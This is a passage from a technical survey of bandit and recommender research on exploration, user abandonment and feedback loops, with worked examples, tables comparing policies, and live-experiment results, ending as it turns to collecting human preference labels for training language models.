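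A system built on a language model may also have priors that nobody declared. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice among three options with different fixed rewards, and varied only the options' names. They measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the names "Highest" and "Lowest" matched the rewards, Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 on the simplest version of the task. When the researchers swapped those two names, it scored 0.79, although trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27, but reached 0.56 in a clothing task whose labels drew on general knowledge.

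The researchers then warned the models that names could mislead, and in some runs also told them to explore. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely, and each condition had only ten runs. Designers can run the same test on their own system by renaming its actions and seeing whether its choices change.

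To check a declared prior against real users, designers can start with each new user's first draft, before any assistant has had a chance to stop drafting. Under Beta(4,1), about 80 of 100 first drafts should be welcome, give or take 4. If users welcome only 60, the prior's mean is too high, and designers can see this long before each assistant could have discovered it on its own. They need a reaction to nearly every first draft, though, or selective response will distort this count too.

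Checking whether the prior has the right strength takes reactions to at least two drafts per user, because one reaction each doesn't show how much users differ. Under Beta(4,1), users who disliked the first draft should welcome the second 67% of the time, and those who liked it 83% of the time. If both groups welcome about 80%, users are more alike than the prior assumes, and the prior should be stronger. Simchowitz and colleagues use the same principle to estimate a prior from earlier runs, in each of which an option is tried at least twice. In their simulations, with six options and ten rounds per run, learners that estimated the prior this way soon did better than one that kept a wrong prior. Halving the error in the estimate takes about four times as many runs.

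A designer can also estimate the risk before release by measuring the model's prediction error on past data. Cai and colleagues prove that this error limits how much regret the model's mistakes can add per round, and *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to choices that depend on context. However, the main version of both methods uses past data that include the outcome of every option, and records from assistants that stopped drafting lack the outcomes that matter most.

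### When to revise the prior, and who decides

None of these studies tests a rule for when designers should revise a declared prior or who should have the authority to do it, so any such rule rests on reasoning. Reviewing the prior after a fixed number of first drafts have been rated, such as 100, ensures that there is evidence to examine. But a pessimistic prior may lead the system to send too few drafts to ever collect 100 ratings, so the declaration should also set a deadline for the review. If almost no drafts have been sent by then, the designers should treat the lack of data as a reason to run a trial. A new model or a new group of users should also prompt a review, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

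The assistant can update its beliefs about one user, and that user should be able to overrule it at once. People should decide whether to change the starting belief for all new users, because an assistant with a dogmatic prior would find no reason in its own records to revise it. A team judged only by complaints is also badly placed to decide, since an assistant that does nothing gets few complaints. Whoever decides should see the value of missed drafts as well as the number of unwelcome ones, and should keep the old prior on record so that others can compare its predictions with what users did.

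## How much to explore when a bad attempt may lose the user

In most of the examples so far, the office assistant lost more by giving up on drafts than by sending another one. This changes if an unwelcome draft can drive the user away. Suppose the assistant has sent one bad draft and now expects the user to welcome a third of its drafts. If the user stays, it will handle 1,000 more messages. Waiting on all of them is worth 500 welcome drafts, and knowing the user's true welcome rate would add about 42. If each unwelcome draft has a 5% chance of making the user leave for good, sending the next draft has an expected loss of about 17 welcome drafts. At a 12% chance, another draft wouldn't be worth the risk even if it revealed the exact welcome rate, and a real draft reveals far less.

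A longer future doesn't change this, because doubling the number of messages doubles both the value of what the assistant could learn and the value of the user it could lose.

Several research groups have built bandit models in which the learner's choices affect how long a person stays. Their advice ranges from never trying most options to starting with the riskiest one. Almost all of it rests on proofs and simulations, so a designer has to work out which model's assumptions fit their system.

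### Why no method keeps everyone

Bastani and colleagues, who found signs of disengagement in the airline data, model each customer as having hidden tastes and a tolerance level, ρ. If a recommendation is worth less than ρ to the customer, the customer leaves for good with probability *p*. Otherwise, the customer stays.

They prove that for any algorithm, some customers' regret grows in proportion to time. Suppose 60% of new customers tolerate only product A and 40% tolerate only product B. Whichever product the platform recommends first, at least 40% of customers get one they can't tolerate. If *p* is 50%, at least 20% of all customers leave after one recommendation, before the platform has learned anything about them.

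Bastani and colleagues construct a set of products for which Thompson sampling and similar standard algorithms eventually lose every customer. In their example, a customer's reaction to one product gives no information about the others. An algorithm that is sure to find the best product in every such problem has to keep offering all of them occasionally, including those the customer can't tolerate, and the customer may leave each time it offers one of those.

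"Eventually" can be a long time, though. Under standard theory, telling a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes roughly 80 tries of the worse option in the first 1,000 rounds and 106 in the first 10,000. If each try has a 1% chance of losing the customer, about 45% of customers remain after 1,000 rounds and 34% after 10,000. If the chance is 10%, almost nobody remains after 1,000 rounds.

A greedy learner can also lose every customer in this model, although its usual fault is exploring too little. Reactions are noisy, so a customer may react badly to a product they normally like. The learner then lowers its estimate of that product and switches to another, which may be one the customer strongly dislikes.

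### The Constrained Bandit

Bastani and colleagues' solution is to rule out risky products before the customer arrives. The Constrained Bandit works as follows:

1. Use existing customers' ratings to describe each product by a short list of numbers, and to estimate how tastes vary across customers.
2. Simulate many new customers and calculate the share who would tolerate each product.
3. Choose the set of products with the highest total of these shares, on the condition that no two products in the set differ by more than a distance γ.
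4. Recommend a random product from the set, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm on that set alone for as long as the customer stays.

In step 3, only the distance limit stops the program from selecting every product, because each one adds something to the total. A small γ gives a set of similar products, most of which a typical customer will tolerate, but the set may leave out the customer's favourite. In a simplified case where each product has *d* features and customers are fairly tolerant, the best value is γ = 1 − ρ√*d*. With four features, the best γ is 0.6 if ρ is 0.2, and 0.2 if ρ is 0.4.

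The idea of fixing the set in advance comes from a simpler version of the problem, which is equivalent to an old scheduling puzzle in which a miner with one machine chooses a mine each day, knowing that the machine may break permanently in some of them. Bastani and colleagues prove that the best policy may never try the options that looked risky at the start. But their bound on the probability that this happens is above zero only if the good options' success rates exceed the tolerance level by more than 0.83. The theorem therefore applies only to very tolerant customers, and the simulations are better evidence for the method.

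The researchers estimated tastes from 100,000 ratings by 671 users in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They then simulated 1,000 new customers, each of whom could receive up to 100 recommendations from a list of 200 films. They compared ordinary Thompson sampling, a greedy learner, and a version of Thompson sampling restricted to a set chosen as above. All three performed well when an intolerable film had a 1% chance of driving the customer away. The restricted version kept customers 1.8 times as long as the other methods when that chance was 10%, 2.14 times as long at 50%, and 2.32 times as long at 100%.

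The simulated customers' tolerance is the weakest part of this experiment, because MovieLens doesn't record why people stop rating. Bastani and colleagues treated the 15% of users with the fewest ratings as disengaged and inferred their tolerance from when they stopped. These users gave an average rating of 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for everyone else. Bastani and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but judging by the figures they give for the two averages, it is only about as large as its standard error. The experiment shows how much the restriction helps if bad recommendations drive people away, but it is weak evidence that this happened on MovieLens.

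In simulations with ten invented products, frequently revising the set in response to a customer's reactions made customers leave sooner. The simulated reactions were very noisy, so an unlucky one could replace a good product in the set with a bad one. Bastani and colleagues recommend keeping the set fixed or revising it only after a large batch of reactions.

The method's main drawback is that people with unusual tastes may find nothing they like in the set and leave. Bastani and colleagues accept this because such customers are rare and catering to them would risk losing the others. But if the platform later re-estimates tastes from the customers who remain, it will give unusual tastes even less weight when it chooses the next set. A platform could reduce this effect by letting people request products outside the set, which would provide some of the missing evidence without risking the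 loss of other customers.

The method also needs an estimate of how tolerant customers are. In the simulations, underestimating their tolerance by 5% did less harm than overestimating it by 5%. The researchers didn't report results for larger errors, which seem likely in practice.

### Exploring after a success

A user who closes an app after a dull video often opens it again the next day. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, study departures like this, which end only the current visit. In their model, the chance that the user leaves depends on their reactions to the current item and the one before it. The learner tries to maximize total likes over many visits.

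Their algorithm is a variant of the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, a standard alternative to Thompson sampling. UCB gives each option a score equal to its average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the highest score. The new algorithm, ULCB, adds the bonus if the user liked the last item and subtracts it if they didn't:

score = x̄ ± √((log *t* + 4 log log *t*) / (2*N*)).

Here x̄ is the option's average, *N* is the number of times the learner has tried it, and *t* counts steps across all visits.

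Suppose the learner has tried option A 200 times with an average of 0.85, and option B 10 times with an average of 0.80. Without the log log term, which the researchers also dropped in their simulations, the bonus is 0.12 for A and 0.52 for B. After a like, A scores 0.97 and B scores 1.32, so the learner tries B. After a dislike, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.28, so it returns to A.

The reason for the switch is clearest in a simple case where the user leaves only after two dislikes in a row. Suppose the user likes the best option 90% of the time and the alternative 60% of the time. Let *V*₁ be the expected number of further likes in the visit if the last item was a success and the learner always uses the best option from then on, and let *V*₀ be the same number if the last item was a failure. Then

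*V*₀ = 0.9(1 + *V*₁) and *V*₁ = 0.9(1 + *V*₁) + 0.1*V*₀,

which gives *V*₀ = 90 and *V*₁ = 99. Choosing the alternative once lowers the chance of a like by 0.3. After a success, a like is worth 10 more than a dislike (the like itself, plus the difference between 99 and 90), so the wrong choice costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 likes. After a failure, a dislike ends the visit, so a like is worth 100 more and the wrong choice costs 30.

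Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on ULCB's long-run regret that, in this example, is a tenth of the limit for UCB. The actual reduction in regret is probably smaller, because only about one choice in 11 follows a failure when the learner uses the best option. If UCB spread its wrong choices evenly, each would lose about 5.5 likes on average. Making all of them after successes would cut this loss to 3 likes, a reduction of about 45%.

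For some users the rule has to be reversed. Suppose a user who dislikes one item always leaves after the next, whatever it is. A wrong choice after a failure then loses only 0.3 of a like, because the user was going to leave anyway, while a wrong choice after a success still loses 3. Yang and colleagues show that the learner should explore after failures when mistakes made then lose fewer likes. ULCB doesn't need the exact departure probabilities, but its designers have to know whether mistakes lose fewer likes after failures or after successes.

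ULCB avoids starvation because it returns to exploring after the next success. This works only if the safe option produces successes the system can record. The office assistant gets no reaction when it waits, so it would never record another success. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every option succeeds at least sometimes.

### When one fixed policy is best

Some systems mainly decide how much to do, such as how many newsletters to send. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models this as choosing a level *x* between 0 and 1. Each user has a hidden limit. The platform earns more from a higher level, but if the level ever exceeds the limit, the user leaves for good.

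Johari and Schmit prove that starting low and raising the level gradually is a mistake if each user's limit stays fixed and the platform knows how limits vary across users. Consider a plan that uses level 0.3 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Users with limits below 0.3 leave at once, and those with limits between 0.3 and 0.5 leave one round later. The platform could have earned more from everyone else by starting at 0.5. It learns from the first round only that a user tolerates 0.3, and it already planned to move to 0.5 in that case. The platform may gain a little from the middle group in the first round, but if that gain were large enough to justify starting at 0.3, it would also justify staying there.

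The best policy is therefore to choose one level and keep it. The best level *x* maximises the reward at *x* multiplied by the share of users whose limit is at least *x*. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward equals *x*, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at 0.5. At that level, half the users leave immediately, and the platform never learns exactly how much the others would tolerate.

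A fixed level is also best if each user's limit changes at random every round, perhaps with their mood, but it should be lower because every round brings a new risk of losing the user. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the best level in the same example is about 0.24. In mixed cases, where a stable limit varies somewhat from round to round, the best level usually rises over time, but a fixed level does almost as well if the variation is small or very large.

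Feedback makes it worthwhile to adapt. In another version of the model, a user may stay after the platform exceeds their limit, and the platform can tell that it went too far. It can then search for the limit by raising the level after a good reaction and lowering it after a bad one. In Johari and Schmit's calculations, if users rarely leave after a mistake, the best first level is higher than without feedback, because the platform can test for users with high limits and lower the level for the rest. If users usually leave and the platform values the future enough, the best first level is lower than without feedback, because even a user with a low limit is worth keeping for a long time.

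In both cases, the platform stops searching before it finds the exact limit. Once the remaining range is narrow, a slightly higher level would bring little extra reward and could still go too far. This holds even if users never leave, because the platform earns nothing in a round where it goes too far. A system that has stopped exploring may therefore have learned enough that further attempts aren't worth the risk, rather than being starved of feedback.

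*Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2021) starts each user with a fixed amount of patience, which falls by one each time the platform goes over the limit. The platform can therefore make several mistakes before losing a user, and it can adapt to each user after a number of rounds that depends on their patience but not on how many users there are. In one version, users report only some of their good and bad experiences. Unreported bad experiences still reduce patience, so a platform that sees few complaints may still be close to losing a user.

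If the platform doesn't know how users' limits vary, it can find out by trying different levels with different users. Johari and Schmit simulated 2,000 users arriving one at a time. The most successful method measured the limits of about 110 users and then used one level for everyone else. Measuring a limit means raising the level until the user leaves, so the platform would lose about 5% of its users to improve the service for the rest. It could avoid some of these losses by asking people who leave what went wrong, or by running a paid trial.

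### When users differ in kind

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, study a recommender whose users stay after each click and may leave after each item they don't click. If all users are alike, the best option isn't always the most popular one. Let *P* be the chance of a click and Λ the chance that a user leaves after not clicking. Always showing the same option then brings an expected

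*P* / (Λ(1 − *P*))

clicks per user. An option with an 80% click rate that loses half of those who don't click brings 8 clicks. One with a 60% click rate that loses only a tenth of them brings 15.

With two types of user, the best policy may change during a visit, because a user who keeps clicking reveals something about their type. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, users leave the first time they don't click, and the system should recommend one category for seven rounds and then switch to the other. They use this example to show that sticking to one category can cause regret that grows in proportion to the number of users. Few users reach the eighth round, though, so switching gains only about one click per 82,000 users.

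In other cases, the choice of category matters a great deal. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes two equally common types of user who leave at their first dislike. One type likes the first category 95% of the time and the other likes it 10% of the time. The second category is safer, with rates of 79% and 81%. A system that maximises the chance of an immediate like would always choose the second category and get 4.01 likes per user on average. Always choosing the first category gives 9.55, although nearly half of all users leave after the first recommendation.

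The safer category keeps more users for the first four rounds but fewer from the fifth onwards, so an operator who compared the two on early retention would choose the worse one. The average also hides large differences between users. The half who dislike the riskier category give it about 0.1 likes each, compared with 4.3 for the safer one, while the other half give it 19 instead of 3.8. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the service owes each user.

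### When users come back and revenue matters

In most of the models so far, what pleases the user also benefits the platform. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, separate the two. In their model, each item brings the platform some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, and the most profitable items may be the least satisfying. More satisfied users are more likely to use the app in the next period. Users who are away may return, but they are less likely to do so than current users are to stay. Calvano and colleagues call this difference "friction". While users are away, the app can't learn from them or win them back.

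More friction always lowers the app's revenue, but it can lead to better treatment of users. In one of the paper's examples, a moderately satisfied user opens the app in 60% of periods and a very satisfied one in 99%, while a dissatisfied user leaves for good. Suppose each use normally brings in 1 unit of revenue, and revenue loses 10% of its value with each period of delay. The app can either give up 3.8 units once to make a moderately satisfied user very satisfied, or show its most profitable content, which brings in 4.8 units immediately but drives the user away. The calculation below follows from the paper's formulas.

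| What the app does | Value if absent users return as readily as active ones stay | Value if absent users never return |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user moderately satisfied | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Gives up 3.8 units to make the user very satisfied | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Takes the quick profit and loses the user | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The app does best by keeping users only moderately satisfied if those who leave return easily, and by investing in their satisfaction if those who leave never return. Calvano and colleagues find this effect mainly where engagement is already high. With a less engaged user, the app may gain little from the investment.

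An app that maximises revenue may keep users only moderately satisfied. It then gets feedback from them less often, and its objective doesn't account for that loss. Designers who want the system to keep learning have to include the value of feedback in the objective.

Bastani and colleagues also considered customers who leave temporarily. In their model, an ordinary bandit algorithm regains its usual long-run guarantee if a bad recommendation makes the customer leave for no more than about the square root of the total time, such as 100 rounds out of 10,000. Restricting the products still helped in their simulations, but it helped less when absences were shorter.

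### Why the models give different advice

In both the Constrained Bandit and the example from Keinan and Ben-Porat, users who leave never return, but the first favours mainstream options and the second favours a gamble, because only the first setting has a safe option. Bastani and colleagues assume that a tolerable product never drives a customer away, so a platform can keep a customer indefinitely by offering only tolerable products. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, users dislike even the safer category about one time in five, and they leave after any dislike. Caution therefore only delays the loss, so it is better to gamble on finding the users who will stay for a long time.

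How much to explore also depends on who benefits from what the system learns. Knowledge of one person's tastes loses most of its value when that person leaves, which is a reason for caution. But if the system is learning about users in general, everyone who comes later can benefit. A platform with many future users can therefore justify taking more risk with some early users, even though they are exposed to the bad attempts without getting the benefit.

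Early choices can also affect who arrives. In *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018), users who prefer an option become more likely to arrive after it succeeds, so an early success attracts people whose reactions make the option look even better. Fans of a neglected option stop arriving, so the platform has less chance to discover that that option could have been more popular. Standard bandit algorithms can explore too little in this setting, whereas in Bastani and colleagues' model they explore too much.

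Designers can find the closest case in the table below. If it isn't clear whether users leave for good or how much they tolerate, a small trial that follows up with users who stop responding will help more than a better algorithm.

| Departure | One user or many | What the designer knows about tolerance | Policy favoured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, but tolerable options carry no risk | One new user, with data from earlier ones | A good estimate | Rule out risky options in advance, then explore among the rest | Bastani and colleagues |
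| Permanent, the first time the system exceeds a fixed limit | One | How limits vary across users | Choose one level at the start and keep it | Johari and Schmit |
| Permanent, the first time the system exceeds a fixed limit | Many in turn | Nothing at first | Use different fixed levels with different users, then settle on the best | Johari and Schmit |
| Possible after each visible mistake | One | How limits vary, and how often users forgive | Start boldly if users usually forgive and carefully if they don't, then settle | Johari and Schmit |
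| Permanent, after several mistakes | Many | Users' patience, but not their limits | Search for each user's limit and stop once the range is narrow | Rangi and colleagues |
| Permanent, at the first dislike, with no safe option | Many, of a few types | How often each type likes each option | Choose for total likes over the whole stay, even if many users leave early | Keinan and Ben-Porat |
| Temporary, ending only the visit | One or many, over repeated visits | Whether mistakes cost more after a success or a failure | Explore where mistakes cost less, which is often after a success | Yang and colleagues |
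| Partial, with a lower chance of return | One | How satisfaction affects use | Invest more in satisfaction when lost users rarely return and engagement is already high | Calvano and colleagues |
| None, but early successes attract similar users | Many | Not relevant | Explore more than standard algorithms do | *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* |

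## What recommender systems have shown about feedback loops

Companies have run recommender systems for decades and can test changes on millions of people, so the evidence about their feedback loops comes from live services as well as from proofs and simulations.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a large video service in which several programs pick candidates from billions of videos, a ranking model scores hundreds of them, and a last step assembles the page. The ranking model learns from people's reactions to earlier recommendations. A video it underrates gets few viewers, so the next version of the model has little evidence to correct the score. People whom the service suits badly also watch less, so the model learns less about their tastes.

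### Narrowing in simulated communities

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, based on their tastes and the item's position in a ranked list. Users knew their tastes almost perfectly, but under the simulation's formula they picked the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable.

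The researchers compared recommenders trained once, halfway through a run of 100 steps, with recommenders retrained at each of the last 90 steps. (The paper also gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, which doesn't fit this description.) They paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, and measured how much the pair's choices overlapped. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices anyway, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under a recommender that was given everyone's tastes.

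After a single training, the excess overlap between users' choices was small and soon faded. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for every recommender except one that chose at random, and users did not benefit. Users who got the least value from their choices tended to have the most excess overlap. These users still made one choice at every step, but the recommender lost information about the items it ranked too low for people to choose.

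*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that tastes stay fixed. In its simulation, the system shows a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and the user's interest in each item shown moves by up to 0.01. For some items, a click raises interest and the lack of a click lowers it, while for others the reverse holds. Four of the five recommenders tested, including Thompson sampling, quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most, while the fifth, which chose items at random, did not.

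Starvation can't be the whole explanation, because a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than Thompson sampling did. Adding a little noise to its scores sped up the drift further, because chance exposure revealed items with a stronger pull, but adding more noise slowed the drift. The best remedy was to keep exploring while adding new items. With five new items at every step, interests under Thompson sampling stopped drifting.

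Exploration can therefore correct a mistaken belief about someone's tastes, but it may not help if the system is changing those tastes. It is unclear how often real recommenders change people's tastes. Jiang and colleagues prove that under rules like theirs, interest in any item the system keeps showing must move to an extreme, so the drift follows from their assumptions. They cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens that found people's choices narrowing over time, but also studies of online news that found evidence against such an effect.

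### When a badly served group leaves

In Chaney's and Jiang's simulations, every user keeps using the system. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when a system serves one group worse, members of that group leave, and developers retrain the system on the users who remain.

Their simplest example has two groups, at −1 and +1, and a system that must choose one number for everybody. For the office assistant, this could be how formal its drafts are, with one group wanting casual drafts (−1) and the other formal ones (+1). A user's error is the squared distance between the level they want and the level they get. Training minimises the average error, so the system picks the average of its current users' preferences. A share e^(−error) of each group then stays for the next round. If 1,000 new users join each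 group every round, the update is

next count = current count × e^(−error) + 1,000.

With 1,582 users in each group, the system picks 0 and everyone has an error of 1. About 37% of each group stay and newcomers replace the rest, so the group sizes don't change. But this balance is unstable. A small gap in size grows by about 10% per round, because the larger group shifts the system's choice towards its own preference and then keeps more of its members. The table starts from a modest gap.

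| Round | Casual group | Formal group | Level chosen | Casual users who stay | Formal users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,500 | −0.06 | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,911 | 1,368 | −0.17 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 2,732 | 1,187 | −0.39 | 69% | 14% |
| 30 | 5,563 | 1,070 | −0.68 | 90% | 6% |

After 30 rounds, the error for the formal group has risen from 1.13 to 2.81, and nearly all the formal users still present have only just arrived. An operator watching the totals would see only improvement, because the number of users has doubled and the average error has fallen from 1.00 to 0.54.

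The outcome depends on how people react to errors. If the share who stayed were e^(−1.5 × error), a small gap would shrink, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would make up most of the users and keep pulling the system back to the middle.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Their training method ignores errors below a threshold and penalises the square of any excess, so the worst-served users have the most influence. In a simulated classification task with two groups that started equal, ordinary training usually failed one of them after about 300 rounds, while the new method kept its accuracy at about 80%. However, faulty or malicious data also produce large errors, which the method treats the same way as errors from a neglected minority.

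The researchers also trained ten autocomplete systems on tweets, varying the training method and the share of tweets in African-American English. They then asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with one of the systems and say whether they would keep using it. They estimated from the answers that the new method would raise the share of African-American English users who stay each round from 70% to 85%. With a constant flow of newcomers, that would double the size of the group in the long run.

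However, the researchers simulated the departures in this study. The workers answered a question about a short paid task that used tweets the researchers had assigned to them. The study therefore supports the claim that people dislike a system that suits them badly, but it doesn't measure how fast a neglected group would shrink.

### Why ordinary tests understate the value of exploration

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the old one. Su and colleagues explain why such tests often find no benefit from exploration, or even a loss. If users who receive exploratory recommendations help discover a good new video, the service can show it to the comparison group as well. Both groups' reactions also go into the same training data, so the comparison group's model improves too. The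 comparison group therefore benefits from exploration without being shown the exploratory recommendations that fail.

The test's small size adds to the problem. Suppose exploration makes recommendations 1% worse for the users who receive it, but the discoveries would make everyone's recommendations 3% better if all users took part. In a test on 5% of users, the discoveries might improve recommendations by only a twentieth as much, or 0.15%. Both groups would get that improvement, so the test would show a loss of 1%, although full adoption would bring a gain of 2%.

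*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when algorithms in a live test share data. It reports signs of this bias in a field experiment on a recommender with millions of users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes one way the bias arises, in which people in the treatment group watch more recently published content and the control algorithm also learns about that content from their reactions.

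One solution is to separate the data from each arm. Su and colleagues gave each arm 5% of the users and its own 5% of the videos, so that exploration in one arm could not improve recommendations in the other. Using the same percentage for both also kept exploration as intensive as it would be after a full launch. In a separate test, they trained each arm's model only on that arm's data. Where separation would waste too much data, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the pooled observations so that each model learns from a distribution like the one its own arm would have produced.

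### What live experiments found

Su and colleagues ran their experiments on one of the largest short-video services, which has billions of users. They compared a system that reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos with one that did not. A video became ineligible for these slots once it had collected a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions it got afterwards. This guards against mistaking extra exposure for quality.

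Within seven days of losing the help, 119% more videos had passed 100 positive reactions in the exploring arm than in the other arm, and 58.5% more had passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of three higher thresholds, which ranged from 10,000 to 10 million reactions. So the slots had uncovered future hits as well as videos of minor interest. The gap also widened over time because creators in the exploring arm went on to make more successful videos.

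These results measure how many videos succeed, not how satisfied viewers are. To connect the two, the researchers hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of daily users who had a satisfactory experience fell, and the drop grew as the weeks passed. This evidence is indirect, because removing random videos isn't the reverse of discovering new ones. The test with separate training data is more direct. Both groups of users had the same non-exploring recommender, but one group's model was trained on data from exploration. Users in that group were more satisfied, and the gap was still growing after three months.

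Systems can explore at this scale with very little loss of engagement. *Online Matching* (2023) reports an experiment that used 6% of user traffic to explore a tenth of roughly ten million new videos, and overall engagement fell by 0.05%.

More recent systems use language models to decide what to explore. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarise each person's interests on a Google video service and suggest new but related topics. Over more than 30 days, total watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Casual users, about whom the service has little data, accounted for most of the gain in satisfied watch time.

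Videos from the suggested new topics were shown 41% less often than videos from established interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them once shown. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking model has difficulty recognising good unfamiliar videos. That is plausible, and it would be feedback starvation inside the ranking model. But a strict ranking model may also show only the best of the unfamiliar videos, in which case people would have been less likely to watch the ones it held back.

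*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that people in a live test watched a wider range of content and finished more of it, and notes that novelty and satisfaction rarely rise together. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), which analyses existing records of film and music choices, finds that the benefit of novelty levels off at a point that differs between users.

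### A campaign for sleep that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports what may be the clearest field example of a recommender escaping feedback starvation, though the result was not what the company said it wanted. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record friendly messages telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after they received one of the videos, so it affected at most one recommendation per person. About 18% of those users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

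In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group that week, and total use was 2.2% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had no evidence that they wanted more. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system changed its recommendations. The treatment group's recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch, which supports this explanation.

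Some details fit this explanation less well. The share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% after the campaign, but the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%. People who stay up later may also watch different things, which would change the mix of videos too. The random assignment shows that the campaign increased viewing, but it is less certain how much of the increase came from the recommender's learning.

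### How far the lessons carry over

The platform in the sleep experiment shows an average user about 400 videos a day. Each fills the screen until the user swipes it away, so almost every one produces a reaction. The office assistant, handling 20 messages a day for someone who rates 2% of drafts, would need nearly three years to collect 400 ratings. Designers with only a few deliberate judgments to learn from can't expect the recommenders' methods to produce similar results.

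An assistant that is learning one person's tastes also has to make all its mistakes with that person. A large video service can spread its mistakes among millions of people, and each poor recommendation wastes a few seconds.

The most serious difference is that people can engage with content they don't approve of. Judged by viewing time, the sleep campaign helped the recommender find content that people wanted, but it made matters worse by the campaign's own stated purpose. More exploration can't resolve this, because it only makes the system better at whatever it measures. Calvano and colleagues point to research that links the pursuit of engagement with clickbait and polarising content.

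Some services therefore also ask people directly. Su and colleagues measure satisfaction using predictions based on surveys. The news recommender in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) surveys its readers partly to learn whether its "passive" users are satisfied. Its operators have to limit their questions because the readers are unpaid volunteers, so even a recommender has few value judgments to learn from.

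The lessons about testing carry over best, because they don't depend on what kind of feedback a system uses. A company that compares a cautious assistant with one that explores should train each only on its own users' reactions, or the cautious one will learn from the other's attempts and look better than it is. The test should run for months, since the benefits in Su and colleagues' experiments were still growing after three. The company should also follow everyone who joined at the start, including those who left, because an average over current users can improve just because dissatisfied users have gone. It should report results for the worst-served people in that starting group.

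Su and colleagues' reserved slots work much like the required trial of ten drafts for an assistant with a pessimistic prior. Their experiment adds the useful check of judging a new kind of action by how users react to it after the guaranteed attempts end.

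## Training language models and agents on few human labels

Companies that train language models usually pay people to compare answers. Paid raters judge whatever pair they are given and don't leave when an answer is bad, so disengagement and selective response play little part at this stage. Feedback starvation can still occur because raters can judge only the answers that a model has written. If the model never writes the kind of answer people would prefer, collecting more labels won't reveal that preference.

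### When to collect the comparisons

The simplest plan is to collect all the comparisons before training starts, but the reward model then has to score more and more answers unlike those the raters saw. Collecting new comparisons during training reduces this problem.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) compared three training schedules on a version of the language model Gemma with about nine billion parameters. Offline training took every pair of answers from the starting model. Periodic training retrained the language model and the reward model from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, then used the new language model to write the next answers. Online training adjusted both models slightly after every 64 comparisons. The table shows how often each schedule had changed the model that wrote the answers.

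| Schedule | Changes by 20,000 labels | Changes by 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | 0 | 7 |
| Online | about 310 | about 3,100 |

With only 20,000 labels, the periodic schedule is still the same as the offline one. Retraining more often would help, but each retraining takes a lot of computing. The online schedule avoids this by updating the existing models, but it needs raters who can return each batch of 64 choices before training continues.

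### Why the preferred answer may never appear

Online training usually explores passively: it samples both answers in each comparison from the current model and relies on chance for variety. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail badly in an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

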